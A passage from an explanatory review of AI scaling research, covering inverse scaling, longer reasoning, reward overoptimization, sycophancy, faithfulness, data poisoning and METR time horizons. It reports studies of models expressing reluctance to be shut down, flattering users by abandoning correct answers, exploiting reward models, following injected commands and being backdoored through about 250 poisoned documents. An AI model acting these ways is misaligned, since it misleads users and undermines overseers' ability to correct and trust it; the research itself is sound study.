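The new format changed the results even without reasoning. In the contest's format, average accuracy on Redefine fell from 82 percent for the smallest model to 48 percent for the largest. In the new format, both models scored 45 percent. The inverse trend disappeared because the smallest model got much worse, while the largest changed little. So some inverse scaling depends on the particular combination of task and prompt, and a forecaster who changes the prompt may get a different curve.

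Reasoning did not always help. On Repetitive Algebra, the largest model given one example scored 65 percent with written reasoning and, depending on the prompt, 79 or 90 percent without it.

### GPT-4 and the reasoning models of 2025

OpenAI used Hindsight Neglect in its 2023 report as an example of a capability that is hard to predict. Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again for GPT-3.5, so extrapolating the trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 scored 100 percent.

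McKenzie and colleagues obtained GPT-4 results for five more tasks. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra, did well on Into the Unknown, and had mixed results on Pattern Match Suppression. On Memo Trap it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. PaLM's curves would have been a poor guide to the results on Into the Unknown and Memo Trap, because PaLM's performance had kept falling with scale on the first and had supposedly turned upward on the second.

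These results do not isolate the effect of scale. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that GPT-4 belongs on the same curve as GPT-3, since its data and training may differ in many ways.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) retested nine of the eleven tasks, all but Prompt Injection and Sig Figs, on three newer models: Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini and o3. These are reasoning models, trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. All three scored above 98 percent on Modus Tollens, and most were nearly perfect on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra. On Resisting Correction, all three improved as they reasoned for longer. The only clear decline was on Memo Trap, where Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with reasoning than without it.

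Gema and colleagues varied the length of the reasoning, not the size of the model, so their results do not retest the original claim. The results do show that several tasks on which larger models once did worse than smaller ones had become easy for leading models by 2025.

### TruthfulQA

The best-known inverse trend is older than the contest. In the original experiments on TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods by Lin, Hilton and Evans, larger models were less truthful. McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to unwanted imitation, since a better model of internet text is also better at reproducing popular falsehoods. (Reports that sycophancy grows with model size raised a similar worry.)

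The inverse scaling on TruthfulQA did not last. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* points out that the curve was U-shaped on BIG-Bench's version of the test. The 2022 study of emergent abilities listed TruthfulQA as emergent, based on Gopher's scores. Within about a year, researchers had therefore used the same benchmark as an example of inverse scaling, U-shaped scaling and emergence, depending on the models and the version of the test.

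### Inverse scaling on ordinary benchmarks

All of these tasks were chosen or written to expose model failures. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, looked for inverse scaling on ordinary benchmarks for models that read both images and text. They tested 19 open models from four families, with 1 to 241 billion parameters, on 29,386 questions divided into subtasks such as organic chemistry or reassembling a jigsaw. For each pair of models in a family, they counted the questions that only the smaller model got right and those that only the larger one did, and recorded a case of inverse scaling if the smaller model's count was higher by at least five.

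Saxena and colleagues found 375 cases in 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6 percent. Taken individually, 133 of these are statistically significant by a standard test. But if the two models in every pair were equally good, up to about 520 comparisons would pass the same test by chance, so the total is weak evidence. They call these tests exploratory.

Some individual results are too large to dismiss this way. On 71 questions about basic economics, Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model correctly answered 31 that the 27-billion-parameter model missed, while the larger model correctly answered only three that the smaller one missed. Thirteen subtasks also showed inverse scaling in at least three of the four model families, which suggests that the tasks themselves contribute to the effect.

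It is less clear whether size is the cause. The largest gap in the jigsaw task was between a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, which scored 84 percent, and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion, which scored 60 percent. The mixture-of-experts model uses only 3 billion parameters for each token, so by that measure it is the smaller one. Leaving out mixture-of-experts models reduces the count from 375 to 193. Models in the same family can also differ in their training data, image encoder and post-training.

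In 87 percent of the combinations of model family and subtask with at least one case of inverse scaling, the curve changed direction instead of falling steadily. The study provides better evidence for uneven progress on narrow skills from one released model to the next than for an inevitable decline in those skills as models get larger.

### Longer reasoning and lower accuracy

Reasoning models gave developers a new quantity to scale, the amount of text a model writes before answering. Writing more usually improves performance, but Gema and colleagues built tasks on which it makes performance worse. Ethan Perez, who had also helped run the Inverse Scaling Prize, oversaw the project. The team tested nine models: three from Anthropic, three from OpenAI, two from the Qwen team and DeepSeek's R1.

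In the simplest task, the model has to count two objects, such as an apple and an orange, after reading irrelevant statistics or computer code. One prompt mentions a board game, a video game and a 13 percent chance that they are imported. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 correctly answered that there were two games. When it used a long chain of thought, the correct answer came up several times, but the model then treated the percentage as relevant and gave 13 × 2 = 26 as its final answer.

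In other tasks, models had to predict students' grades from their habits or solve logic puzzles with up to 64 cells. The study also included 15 sets of questions about behavior relevant to safety, including one on how the model feels about being shut down.

Gema and colleagues varied reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled setup, they told the model how many tokens to spend on reasoning. In the natural setup, they sampled five answers to each question, ranked them by length and compared accuracy at each rank.

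| Task | Model | Setup | Shortest reasoning | Longest reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, with statistics | Claude Opus 4 | Both | Nearly 100% | 85–90% |
| Counting, with code | Claude Opus 4 | Controlled | Nearly 100% | About 80% |
| Counting, with five statistics | DeepSeek R1 | Natural | 70% | 30% |
| Accepts being shut down | Claude Sonnet 4 | Controlled | 60% | 47% |
| Accepts being shut down | o3 | Controlled | 72% | 76% |

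The pattern differed between models. In the controlled setup, o3's performance was steady on counting with statistics and improved with longer reasoning on counting with code. o3 had more trouble when a trivial question resembled a famous puzzle, such as the birthday paradox, and did better when extra distractors made the puzzle harder to recognize.

On the grades task, Claude Opus 4 at first relied mainly on study hours, the best predictor, but gave more weight to sleep and stress as it reasoned longer. Eight or sixteen worked examples removed this effect for every model except o3-mini.

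The shutdown result is the most alarming but also the least general. Gema and colleagues focused on that set of questions because it showed a clear trend, while most of the other safety questions showed flat or noisy trends. Claude Sonnet 4 also often questioned whether its stated wish to continue was real.

The accuracy results also warrant caution. The team designed the tasks to expose this failure and acknowledges that synthetic tasks may not show how it would appear in practice. Longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks, but the models wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens there, so this was a weak test. Philosophical remarks and other distractors far removed from mathematics or code lowered accuracy by two points at most.

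The natural setup also cannot show that length causes errors. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that models think for longer on harder problems, so longer answers could be less accurate overall even if length did no harm. Gema and colleagues avoided that problem by ranking answers to the same question, but an error may still cause the length if a model writes more because it is stuck. This seems to matter on the logic puzzles, where accuracy fell with length in the natural setup but the controlled setup gave mixed results, with some models improving. The best evidence for a causal effect is therefore the Claude models' decline on the counting tasks, which appeared when the researchers set the budget themselves.

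Later studies replicated part of the pattern. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) used the natural setup on four existing benchmarks. Longer answers were less accurate on two and more accurate on the other two. When the researchers added misleading material to the prompts, longer answers were less accurate on all four benchmarks for every model tested. This supports the role of distractors but leaves the same uncertainty about cause and effect.

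*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 models on factual questions. Raising the reasoning effort directly gave a milder result, with accuracy levelling off rather than declining for most models. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much with almost no change in accuracy. GPT-5 gained a few points on one benchmark between low and medium effort, then nothing more at high effort. Some models, including GPT-5 mini, gave more false answers as they reasoned for longer.

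*Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes accuracy that rises with longer reasoning, then falls as models start to repeat themselves or abandon a correct answer. That would reconcile many of these findings, since a study that covers only one side of the peak would find only a gain or only a loss. None of these studies is recent enough to include the frontier models of late 2026.

### A passing stage or a lasting fault

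Inverse scaling can be read as a stage that models pass through before they do the task properly. Hindsight Neglect is the best evidence for this. Performance fell and then recovered both within the PaLM family and between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and reasoning models now find the task easy. Later models also do well on Modus Tollens and Into the Unknown, though better data or post-training may explain this as much as size does.

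On the other reading, performance falls because of a flaw in what training rewards, and scale makes the flaw worse. The Prompt Injection task fits this reading better. Models improved at copying the sentence up to about 10^21 FLOP, then got worse as they became more likely to follow the command hidden in it. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions had some of the highest losses. McKenzie and colleagues expected this problem to persist because a language model receives instructions and untrusted text in the same stream. They suggested training models to tell the two apart.

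Longer reasoning may be a similar case. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that an audio model's accuracy collapsed as its reasoning grew longer, and that rewarding the quality of the reasoning steps during training made reasoning improve accuracy instead. This suggests that a change in training can fix a problem that more compute alone had made worse, but the result may not apply to reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens, since accuracy peaked at only 35 to 40.

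The first reading fits the results on the prize tasks better, and it is reasonable to expect later models to answer simple trick questions correctly, but this doesn't justify assuming that a particular failure will go away. McKenzie and colleagues thought that tasks with distractors or misleading examples were the most likely to recover, and that tasks involving strong priors or imitation were harder to predict. GPT-4's failure on Memo Trap and success on Hindsight Neglect fit that division, but Pattern Match Suppression, a distractor task, had still not recovered on the largest PaLM model. McKenzie and colleagues also made these categories after seeing the results, and eleven tasks are too few to show whether the categories can predict the next reversal.

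## Laws about specific behaviors: reward overoptimization, sycophancy and others

While the Inverse Scaling Prize collected unrelated failures, other researchers have measured how a single behavior changes as models grow or as training optimizes for it more strongly. The best-tested law of this kind concerns reward models, which score answers in place of a human judge.

### The reward overoptimization law

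A reward model only approximates what people want. If people tend to prefer longer answers because they contain more information, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. Optimizing a language model against the reward model's score will first improve its answers and then only lengthen them. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.

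Gao and colleagues studied how far a developer can optimize a language model against a reward model before quality falls. In place of human judges, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller proxy reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and recorded the gold model's score as the true reward.

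They compared two ways of optimizing. Best-of-n sampling only selects among n finished answers, while reinforcement learning changes the language model's parameters so that it writes higher-scoring answers in the first place. The true reward R follows a different curve in each case:

- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − β·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

As before, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constants α and β are fitted and are unrelated to the exponents of the same names in the Chinchilla formula. A larger α makes the reward rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it turn down sooner.

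With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n formula gives these values:

| Distance d | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward R | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0 |

The true reward peaks at d = 5 and returns to zero at d = 10, where the chosen answers are on average no better than the starting model's unselected answers.

For best-of-n sampling, d depends only on n, because the KL divergence is log n − (n−1)/n. Reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers to each question, so a real experiment can show the decline only where β is larger. Small proxies have a larger β, and their curves turn down at a smaller d.

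With the same constants, the reinforcement learning formula gives a very different curve, which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). For α = 1 and β = 0.1, the peak is at about d = 8,100. If β is 0.5 instead, the curve peaks at d = 2.7 and returns to zero at d = 7.4. Gao and colleagues note that this formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

As the proxies grew, both constants in the best-of-n formula changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α worked for every proxy size, and only β fell as the proxies grew. Researchers can therefore use curves fitted to small proxies to estimate how high the true reward will rise with a larger one. More preference data also helped, but the gains were less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

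KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization across methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n sampling to get the same improvement, so no single KL limit is safe for both.

### Why the reward rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues offered reasons for their formulas only after fitting them. If the proxy's score is the true quality of an answer plus random noise, picking the answer with the highest score partly selects for high noise. When quality and noise are both normally distributed with the same variance, only half of each gain in the proxy's score is a gain in quality. Noise of this kind lowers the slope of the curve, so it affects α, but it cannot make quality fall.

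The fall must have another cause, and Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. Among ordinary answers, longer ones may tend to be better, and the proxy can't learn from them that this stops being true at extreme lengths. If so, β measures how badly the proxy fails on unfamiliar answers, which would explain why β shrinks as proxies get larger. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it separately.

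The reinforcement learning formula also predicts the effect of periodically collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model. Doing this k times would add βd·log k to the final reward, provided that the constants stay the same from round to round. Gao and colleagues left this for later work.

In their advance test, a formula based on up to 1,000 answers held at 60,000. That 60-fold increase raised d only from 2.4 to 3.2, so the extrapolation was smaller than it sounds. They also could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score, which is the only score a developer without a gold model sees, and their extrapolations of it came out too low.

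### Tests on other models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the experiment with open models. They used a Pythia language model with 1.4 billion parameters, proxy reward models with 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model that another team had trained on human preferences.

The replication could sample at most 12,500 answers per question, or d = 2.9, and within that range any decline in true reward under best-of-n sampling was hard to see. The decline became clear when the researchers flipped a quarter of the gold model's choices before training the proxies. This much noise is realistic, since human raters often disagree about a quarter of the time or more, but the original experiment hadn't needed it. With the noise added, the true reward followed a similar trend to the original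 across different proxy sizes and amounts of data. Overoptimization also appeared under reinforcement learning.

Coste and colleagues reasonably call this a qualitative reproduction. It supports the rise and fall but provides little evidence about whether the exact formula carries over, and none about whether α and β do.

Their sample answers show what overoptimization looks like. The language model trained against a single proxy correctly named the airport closest to Seattle, then kept repeating that it was a major hub for various airlines.

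The random seed also affected overoptimization. The team trained five proxies that differed only in their seed. In the runs without label noise, the proxy with the worst validation loss showed no overoptimization under best-of-n sampling, while others with a better loss did. Gao and colleagues had suspected that proxies with equal validation loss would be equally robust, and found weak evidence for this. The new results suggest that validation loss is too coarse to predict robustness, at least when the differences in loss are small.

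Combining proxies can also prevent the decline. Coste and colleagues scored each answer with all five proxies and used either the lowest score or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Neither method overoptimized under best-of-n sampling. Under reinforcement learning, both needed a small additional penalty for moving away from the starting model. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times larger, which reduced performance considerably. The law therefore describes optimization against a single reward model, and combining several produces a different curve.

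Some methods have no separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), for instance, trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods on models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. All three methods overoptimized in a consistent way as the models moved further from their starting point. Overoptimization therefore doesn't depend on having a separate reward model to exploit, though the team lacked the resources to test larger models.

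### How much preference data is worth

Neither the original law nor these retests gave a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias of MIT proposed one in September 2026, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With M comparisons in the training data and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the largest gain in true reward grows roughly as

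√min(log M, K)

In this argument, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Choosing the best of n draws gives an average gain of at most σ√(2·log n), and the KL divergence of that choice is close to log n. More generally, no method limited to a divergence of K can gain more than σ√(2K). This explains why the reward in the best-of-n formula starts out proportional to d. For n = 1,000, the exact KL divergence gives a limit of 3.4 standard deviations, and the actual average gain is about 3.2.

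The amount of comparison data also limits the gain, and the lower of the two limits applies. A dataset of M comparisons mentions at most 2M answers, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. If a share p of answers is relevant to a given question, the developer is in effect choosing among about 2pM known candidates, so the gain cannot exceed σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)).

Logarithms grow slowly, so extra data helps little. If every answer were relevant, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million would raise the limit from 3.9 to 5.4 standard deviations. The theory also implies that ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 nats more divergence.

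To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest true reward each proxy reached with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 57 percent for a straight line in M. The pattern also held for a second optimization method and when about a third of the labels were wrong.

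The evidence that gains grow very slowly is strong, but the evidence for the square root is weaker. A curve based on plain log M explained 99.0 percent in the same test and fit slightly better than the square root for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. Log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, so the two curves have almost the same shape over that range. The square root does fit better for the larger proxies when the labels are clean.

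Two features of the design also complicate the result. The team added data by adding questions, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two questions and the largest covered 1,000. More variety may have helped as much as more comparisons. The team also found each peak by looking at the gold scores, which a real developer could not do. The theory gives only a ceiling on the gain and does not predict how fast the reward falls past the peak.

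### Every judge was a model

In all of these tests the "true" reward came from another neural network. Gao and colleagues' gold model even had the same GPT-3 architecture as its proxies. A small network might imitate a large one more easily than it imitates people, or fail in different ways. Coste and colleagues came somewhat closer to human judgment by using a gold model trained on human preferences, but that model is itself a proxy of the kind the law describes. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences as something still to test.

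Raters also make mistakes that a fixed gold model cannot represent, such as choosing an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues point out that this gap between what raters pick and what they want is a second source of overoptimization, which their setup leaves out. They also warn that the law may break for models capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and advise caution in extrapolating it.

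One well-documented mistake is favoring answers that agree with the user. In a 2023 study of preference data, Mrinank Sharma and others found that agreement with the user's stated views was among the best predictors of which answer a rater would prefer. A reward model that learns this pattern will reward sycophancy.

### Does sycophancy grow with size?

In 2022, Ethan Perez and others at Anthropic reported that larger language models, up to 52 billion parameters, agreed more often with a user's stated opinion. They gave each model a short biography of a user that included an opinion, for example on politics or the state of language research, and then asked for the model's own view. Training on human feedback did not reduce this sycophancy. It also appeared in models without that training, which was surprising because learning to predict text does not obviously reward flattery.

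Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found the same trend in Google's PaLM. On the same three sets of questions, scaling from 8 to 62 billion parameters increased agreement with the user by 19.8 percent, and scaling from 62 to 540 billion increased it by another 10.0 percent. Training the 8-billion-parameter model to follow instructions increased it by 26.0 percent. When they removed the user's opinion, the models no longer preferred the answers that matched it. They suggest that larger models may simply be better at working out which option the user would choose.

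They also tried statements such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest of the instruction-trained models rejected these nearly every time, but when the user claimed to agree with the statements, models of every size tended to agree too.

The law appeared to survive a test on another company's models at ten times the size. But in August 2023 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist ran the questions about language research on OpenAI's base models, which have had only pretraining, and found almost no sycophancy at any size. The largest of the older models agreed with the user 54 percent of the time, where 50 percent is chance. Copying the ending of Anthropic's prompt raised this to 57 percent, and switching to Anthropic's scoring method made little difference. Among OpenAI's models, only some later ones with further training clearly favored the user's view.

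The failed replication shows that making a pretrained model larger does not always make it more likely to agree with a stated opinion, though the original measurements may still be correct. The cause of the difference is still unknown. It could be the pretraining data, which none of the three companies had published.

Jerry Wei's team also showed that the behavior is easy to change. They briefly trained each instruction-trained model further on examples in which the truth of a claim had nothing to do with the user's opinion. This took about 20 minutes for the 8-billion-parameter model. Agreement on the opinion questions then fell by 4.7 to 10.0 percent, and the larger models rejected the false sums almost perfectly whatever the user said. The smallest model got worse and always accepted them. Because 1,000 training steps can alter the trend, it is of little use for predicting how the next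 generation of products will behave.

### Questions with a right answer

Later studies mostly counted how often a model gave up a correct answer to a factual question. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) explains that this count can mislead because whether an answer flips depends both on how strongly the model initially preferred the right answer and on how far the user's claim shifted that preference.

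Suppose a model's log-probability for the right answer is 2 nats higher than for the wrong one, and a user's claim shifts the difference by 3 nats toward the wrong answer. The model's answer flips. If further training raises the initial lead to 6 nats, the same 3-nat shift no longer changes the answer, and the model looks more resistant even though the claim moved it just as much.

De Marez and colleagues measured both quantities in 56 open models from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. They kept only questions for which the model already preferred the right answer, then tried 13 kinds of social pressure. An expert's endorsement of the wrong answer flipped 55 percent of answers. A user who suggested the wrong answer flipped 47 percent when very sure and 17 percent when very unsure. A user who mentioned being a professor but favored no answer flipped less than 1 percent.

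Larger models flipped less if they had been trained to follow instructions, even on questions where the initial lead was similar relative to what was typical for each model. Among base models, the flip rate hardly changed with size. Larger base models started with a bigger lead, but claims also moved some of their answers further. Below about 7 billion parameters, instruction training did not reliably reduce flipping, and when it increased flipping, the increase tended to be large.

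This is the best-controlled evidence on size, and it contradicts the simple claim that bigger models are more sycophantic. But it is limited to models with at most 32 billion parameters, which answered by choosing between two options with a single letter.

Other results on model size are mixed. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) also reports that larger models give up correct answers less often, but they were no better at correcting their own wrong ones. In *Sycophancy under Pressure*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) saw no clear link with size on science questions. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters resisted sycophancy better than one with 72 billion, and Google's lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted it better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Knowing the subject did help, since models with higher accuracy on the plain questions tended to resist more.

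*Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) reports the reverse on hard math problems that came with a wrong hint, where stronger models followed the hint more often. GPT-3.5 never followed it on the hard problems but did on 24 to 32 percent of easier ones, perhaps because it could not connect the hint to a hard problem. The analysis of the frontier model covers only eight failures, in which the model typically worked out the right answer, noted that the hint was wrong, and still gave the hint as its answer.

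*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two OpenAI models and shows another way that sycophancy scores can mislead. The newer reasoning model, o3, gave in to pressure 18 percent of the time, while GPT-4.1 did so only 13 percent of the time. But GPT-4.1 already had such a strong tendency to accept statements as true that pressure could do little to increase it, so a low rate of giving in can mean that a model was agreeable from the start.

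### Two behaviors under one name

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, looked for the point in training at which sycophancy appears. They tested 13 checkpoints from five families of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each family had a base model and at least one further-trained version, and some had every stage in between. The multiple-choice questions came from four datasets, and the user's claim came at one of two moments.

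In one setup, a claim such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question, and every base model already shifted toward the named option. Base models also ranked sources much as their later versions did, giving a professor more weight than a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Across ten comparisons between kinds of claim, the direction was the same before and after further training in 196 of 200 cases. So this deference comes from pretraining. A good part of the effect remained when the prompt mentioned an option without recommending it, so the deference isn't purely flattery.

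Further training increased the models' lead for their preferred answer by a factor of about 2 to 20. They changed answers less often as a result, although the claims shifted their preferences no less than before. Models with leads this large also keep their wrong answers when someone offers the right one.

In the other setup, the model answered first, and the user then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers. Every version with further training gave up correct answers more often than its base model, whether it had held them loosely or firmly. The released models backed down 6 to 52 percent of the time even on the fifth of answers they held most firmly.

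Models changed correct answers more often when the user named an alternative. Saying "I think the answer is B" changed 12 to 52 percent of correct answers when it came before the question and 61 to 100 percent when it came as a reply to the model's answer. Released models from three of the model lines changed nearly all of even their firmest answers. The exception, Qwen2.5 Instruct, changed about a quarter of them, fewer than its base model did.

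Researchers had used "sycophancy" to mean both deferring to a claim in the prompt and giving in when challenged. Those who measured deference would find it in base models and attribute it to pretraining, while those who measured giving in would find it only after further training and attribute it to that training. Yao and colleagues think this ambiguity explains much of the disagreement, and they are probably right about the question of where sycophancy comes from.

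It does not settle how model size affects sycophancy. Perez, Jerry Wei's team and nostalgebraist all measured base models' agreement with an opinion stated in the prompt, but they got different answers. Yao and colleagues asked only questions with a right answer, so agreement on matters of opinion may be a third behavior.

Yao and colleagues tested the effect of size in models of up to 72 billion parameters, using claims placed before the question. Larger base models were hardly firmer than small ones, and claims moved them about as far. De Marez and colleagues did find a bigger lead in larger base models, but their range began at 0.3 billion parameters, where there is more to gain. Smaller base models gave more weight to the user than to a professor, but this preference faded or reversed in larger ones. Yao and colleagues don't report whether size affects giving in when challenged, the behavior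 that matters most in a conversation with an assistant.

| Study | What the user does | Models | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and others | States an opinion beforehand | Anthropic, up to 52 billion parameters | Larger models agree more |
| Jerry Wei and colleagues | States an opinion beforehand | PaLM, 8 to 540 billion | Larger models agree more |
| nostalgebraist | States an opinion beforehand | OpenAI base models | None |
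| De Marez and colleagues | Gives a wrong answer beforehand | 56 open models, 0.3 to 32 billion | Larger instruction-trained models flip less, base models about the same |
| Zhang and colleagues | Misleads the model in one turn or several | Open and commercial models | No clear trend |
| Yao and colleagues | Gives an answer beforehand | Llama and Qwen, 7 to 72 billion | Claims move larger models about as far |

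### Faithfulness, incoherence and poisoning

Safety researchers have proposed similar laws for other behaviors. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and others at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning produces its answer. They measured how often the answer changed when the model had to respond without reasoning first. If it rarely changed, the reasoning might not have produced the answer. By this measure, a 13-billion-parameter model depended on its reasoning the most, and larger models depended less on theirs.

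Oliver Bentham and others repeated the test on three other model families in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) and reproduced the trend under some conditions. But weak models often favor one answer letter whatever the question, which makes their reasoning look irrelevant. After the researchers corrected for this bias, the small models looked much more faithful, and the score closely tracked accuracy. A model that can answer an easy question without reasoning will give the same answer when the reasoning is removed, and that doesn't make the reasoning dishonest. The trend may therefore not have been a trend in faithfulness.

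*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) examines whether capable models will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. It splits a model's error into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which differs between attempts, and defines incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. Failures became more incoherent as models reasoned and acted for longer. The effect of model size depended on the experiment, although larger models were more incoherent in several.

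Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while behavior becomes more consistent. If the error from bias falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and the error from variance falls from 0.10 to 0.05, incoherence doubles from 25 to 50 percent. A retest should therefore report both bias and variance. It also has to separate the effect of longer reasoning from that of harder questions.

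Researchers studying data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful documents in a model's training text, had usually assumed that the attacker must control a fixed share of the data. Larger models would then be harder to poison, since they train on more text. In 2025, Alexandra Souly and others tested this assumption on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found instead that the number of documents needed stayed nearly constant. About 250 documents had a similar effect at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It is still unknown whether this holds for much larger models or more complicated behaviors.

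### Why the reward law held up better

The reward overoptimization law has held up better than any of the claims about sycophancy, faithfulness or incoherence, in large part because Gao and colleagues defined what they were measuring. In best-of-n sampling, d follows exactly from the number of answers, and the true reward is defined as the gold model's score. Other teams can dispute whether a gold model is a good substitute for people, but what the experiment measured is clear. Researchers studying sycophancy, by contrast, used the same word for several quantities and then compared the trends.

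Gao and colleagues could also vary the size of the reward model while keeping the language model, the questions and the judge the same. Most comparisons of sycophancy use released models, which differ in data and post-training as well as size. When De Marez and colleagues separated size from instruction training, they found that the effect of size depended on instruction training, so no single trend with size could be right.

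The rising part of the reward curve can also be derived. Choosing the best of many roughly normal draws gives a gain proportional to d whatever network does the scoring, so there was reason to expect the same rise in Pythia and Qwen models as in GPT-3. The decline has no such derivation, and Coste and colleagues had trouble reproducing it without label noise. The decline also changed when they combined several reward models.

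Gao and colleagues got a clean law by replacing human judges with a model, and the retests did the same. Nobody has yet fitted the curve for human judges. Developers can rely on the general warning that a proxy's score will keep rising after real quality has stopped improving, but they must measure again where that happens for each reward model and each method.

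## Trends across released models over time

The best-known curves of AI progress plot the scores of released models against their release dates, and forecasters extend these curves into the future.

Such a trend is different from a scaling law, which describes what happens when a developer changes N, D or C and keeps the rest of the recipe. A release date has no effect of its own. It stands in for everything that changed in the meantime, including spending, training methods and the better text whose value Patel and Han measured. Roughly,

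gain per year = (gain per tenfold increase in compute) × (tenfold increases per year) + gain from better methods and data

If each tenfold increase in compute adds 8 points to a score, and compute quadruples every year (0.6 orders of magnitude), then compute adds 4.8 points a year. If compute budgets stop growing, this part of the trend disappears, even though the scaling law still holds. Faster budget growth would steepen the trend without any new discovery.

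These trends also depend on which models are included. Many include only models that beat every earlier release, and companies decide when to release a model and in what form. Nobody can rerun the past with different budgets, so the main test of a trend is whether later models fall on the line.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, introduced the time horizon in a study published in March 2025. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model itself may take more or less time.

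METR has skilled people attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the models on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve for each model:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's horizon and s is the steepness of the curve. If h is one hour and s is 1, the model succeeds on 80 percent of 15-minute tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks. METR then plots the logarithm of h against the release date and fits a straight line. In March 2025, the fitted line implied that h doubled about every seven months. METR noted that h might have doubled faster in 2024, every three to five months, but it had data from only six models.

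The original set had 170 tasks. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, 66 of them took people 30 seconds or less, 97 mostly took between one minute and five hours, and seven took at least eight hours. The 97 came from a larger collection in which about a third of the tasks have public solutions, so models may have seen some answers in training. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks of the lengths that mattered for the leading models of late 2025. Solving one or two more of them would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon.

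Early in 2026, METR added longer tasks to its test set and removed flawed ones. On the revised set, time horizons doubled about every four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and about every three months for those released in 2025 alone.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons has proved more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that METR treats the human times as exact, although some come from only a few attempts and others are estimates for tasks that nobody finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of this reanalysis. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

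This is expected, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number does not change the slope, whereas one that grows with task length would. If METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, their times are too short, so the horizons of recent models are too low. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Curve-fitting choices can also affect estimates for new models more than those for old ones. METR (2026) reported in March that fixing one modeling mistake had lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent, with a smaller effect on earlier models. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 20 percent reduction is equivalent to a little over a month of progress.

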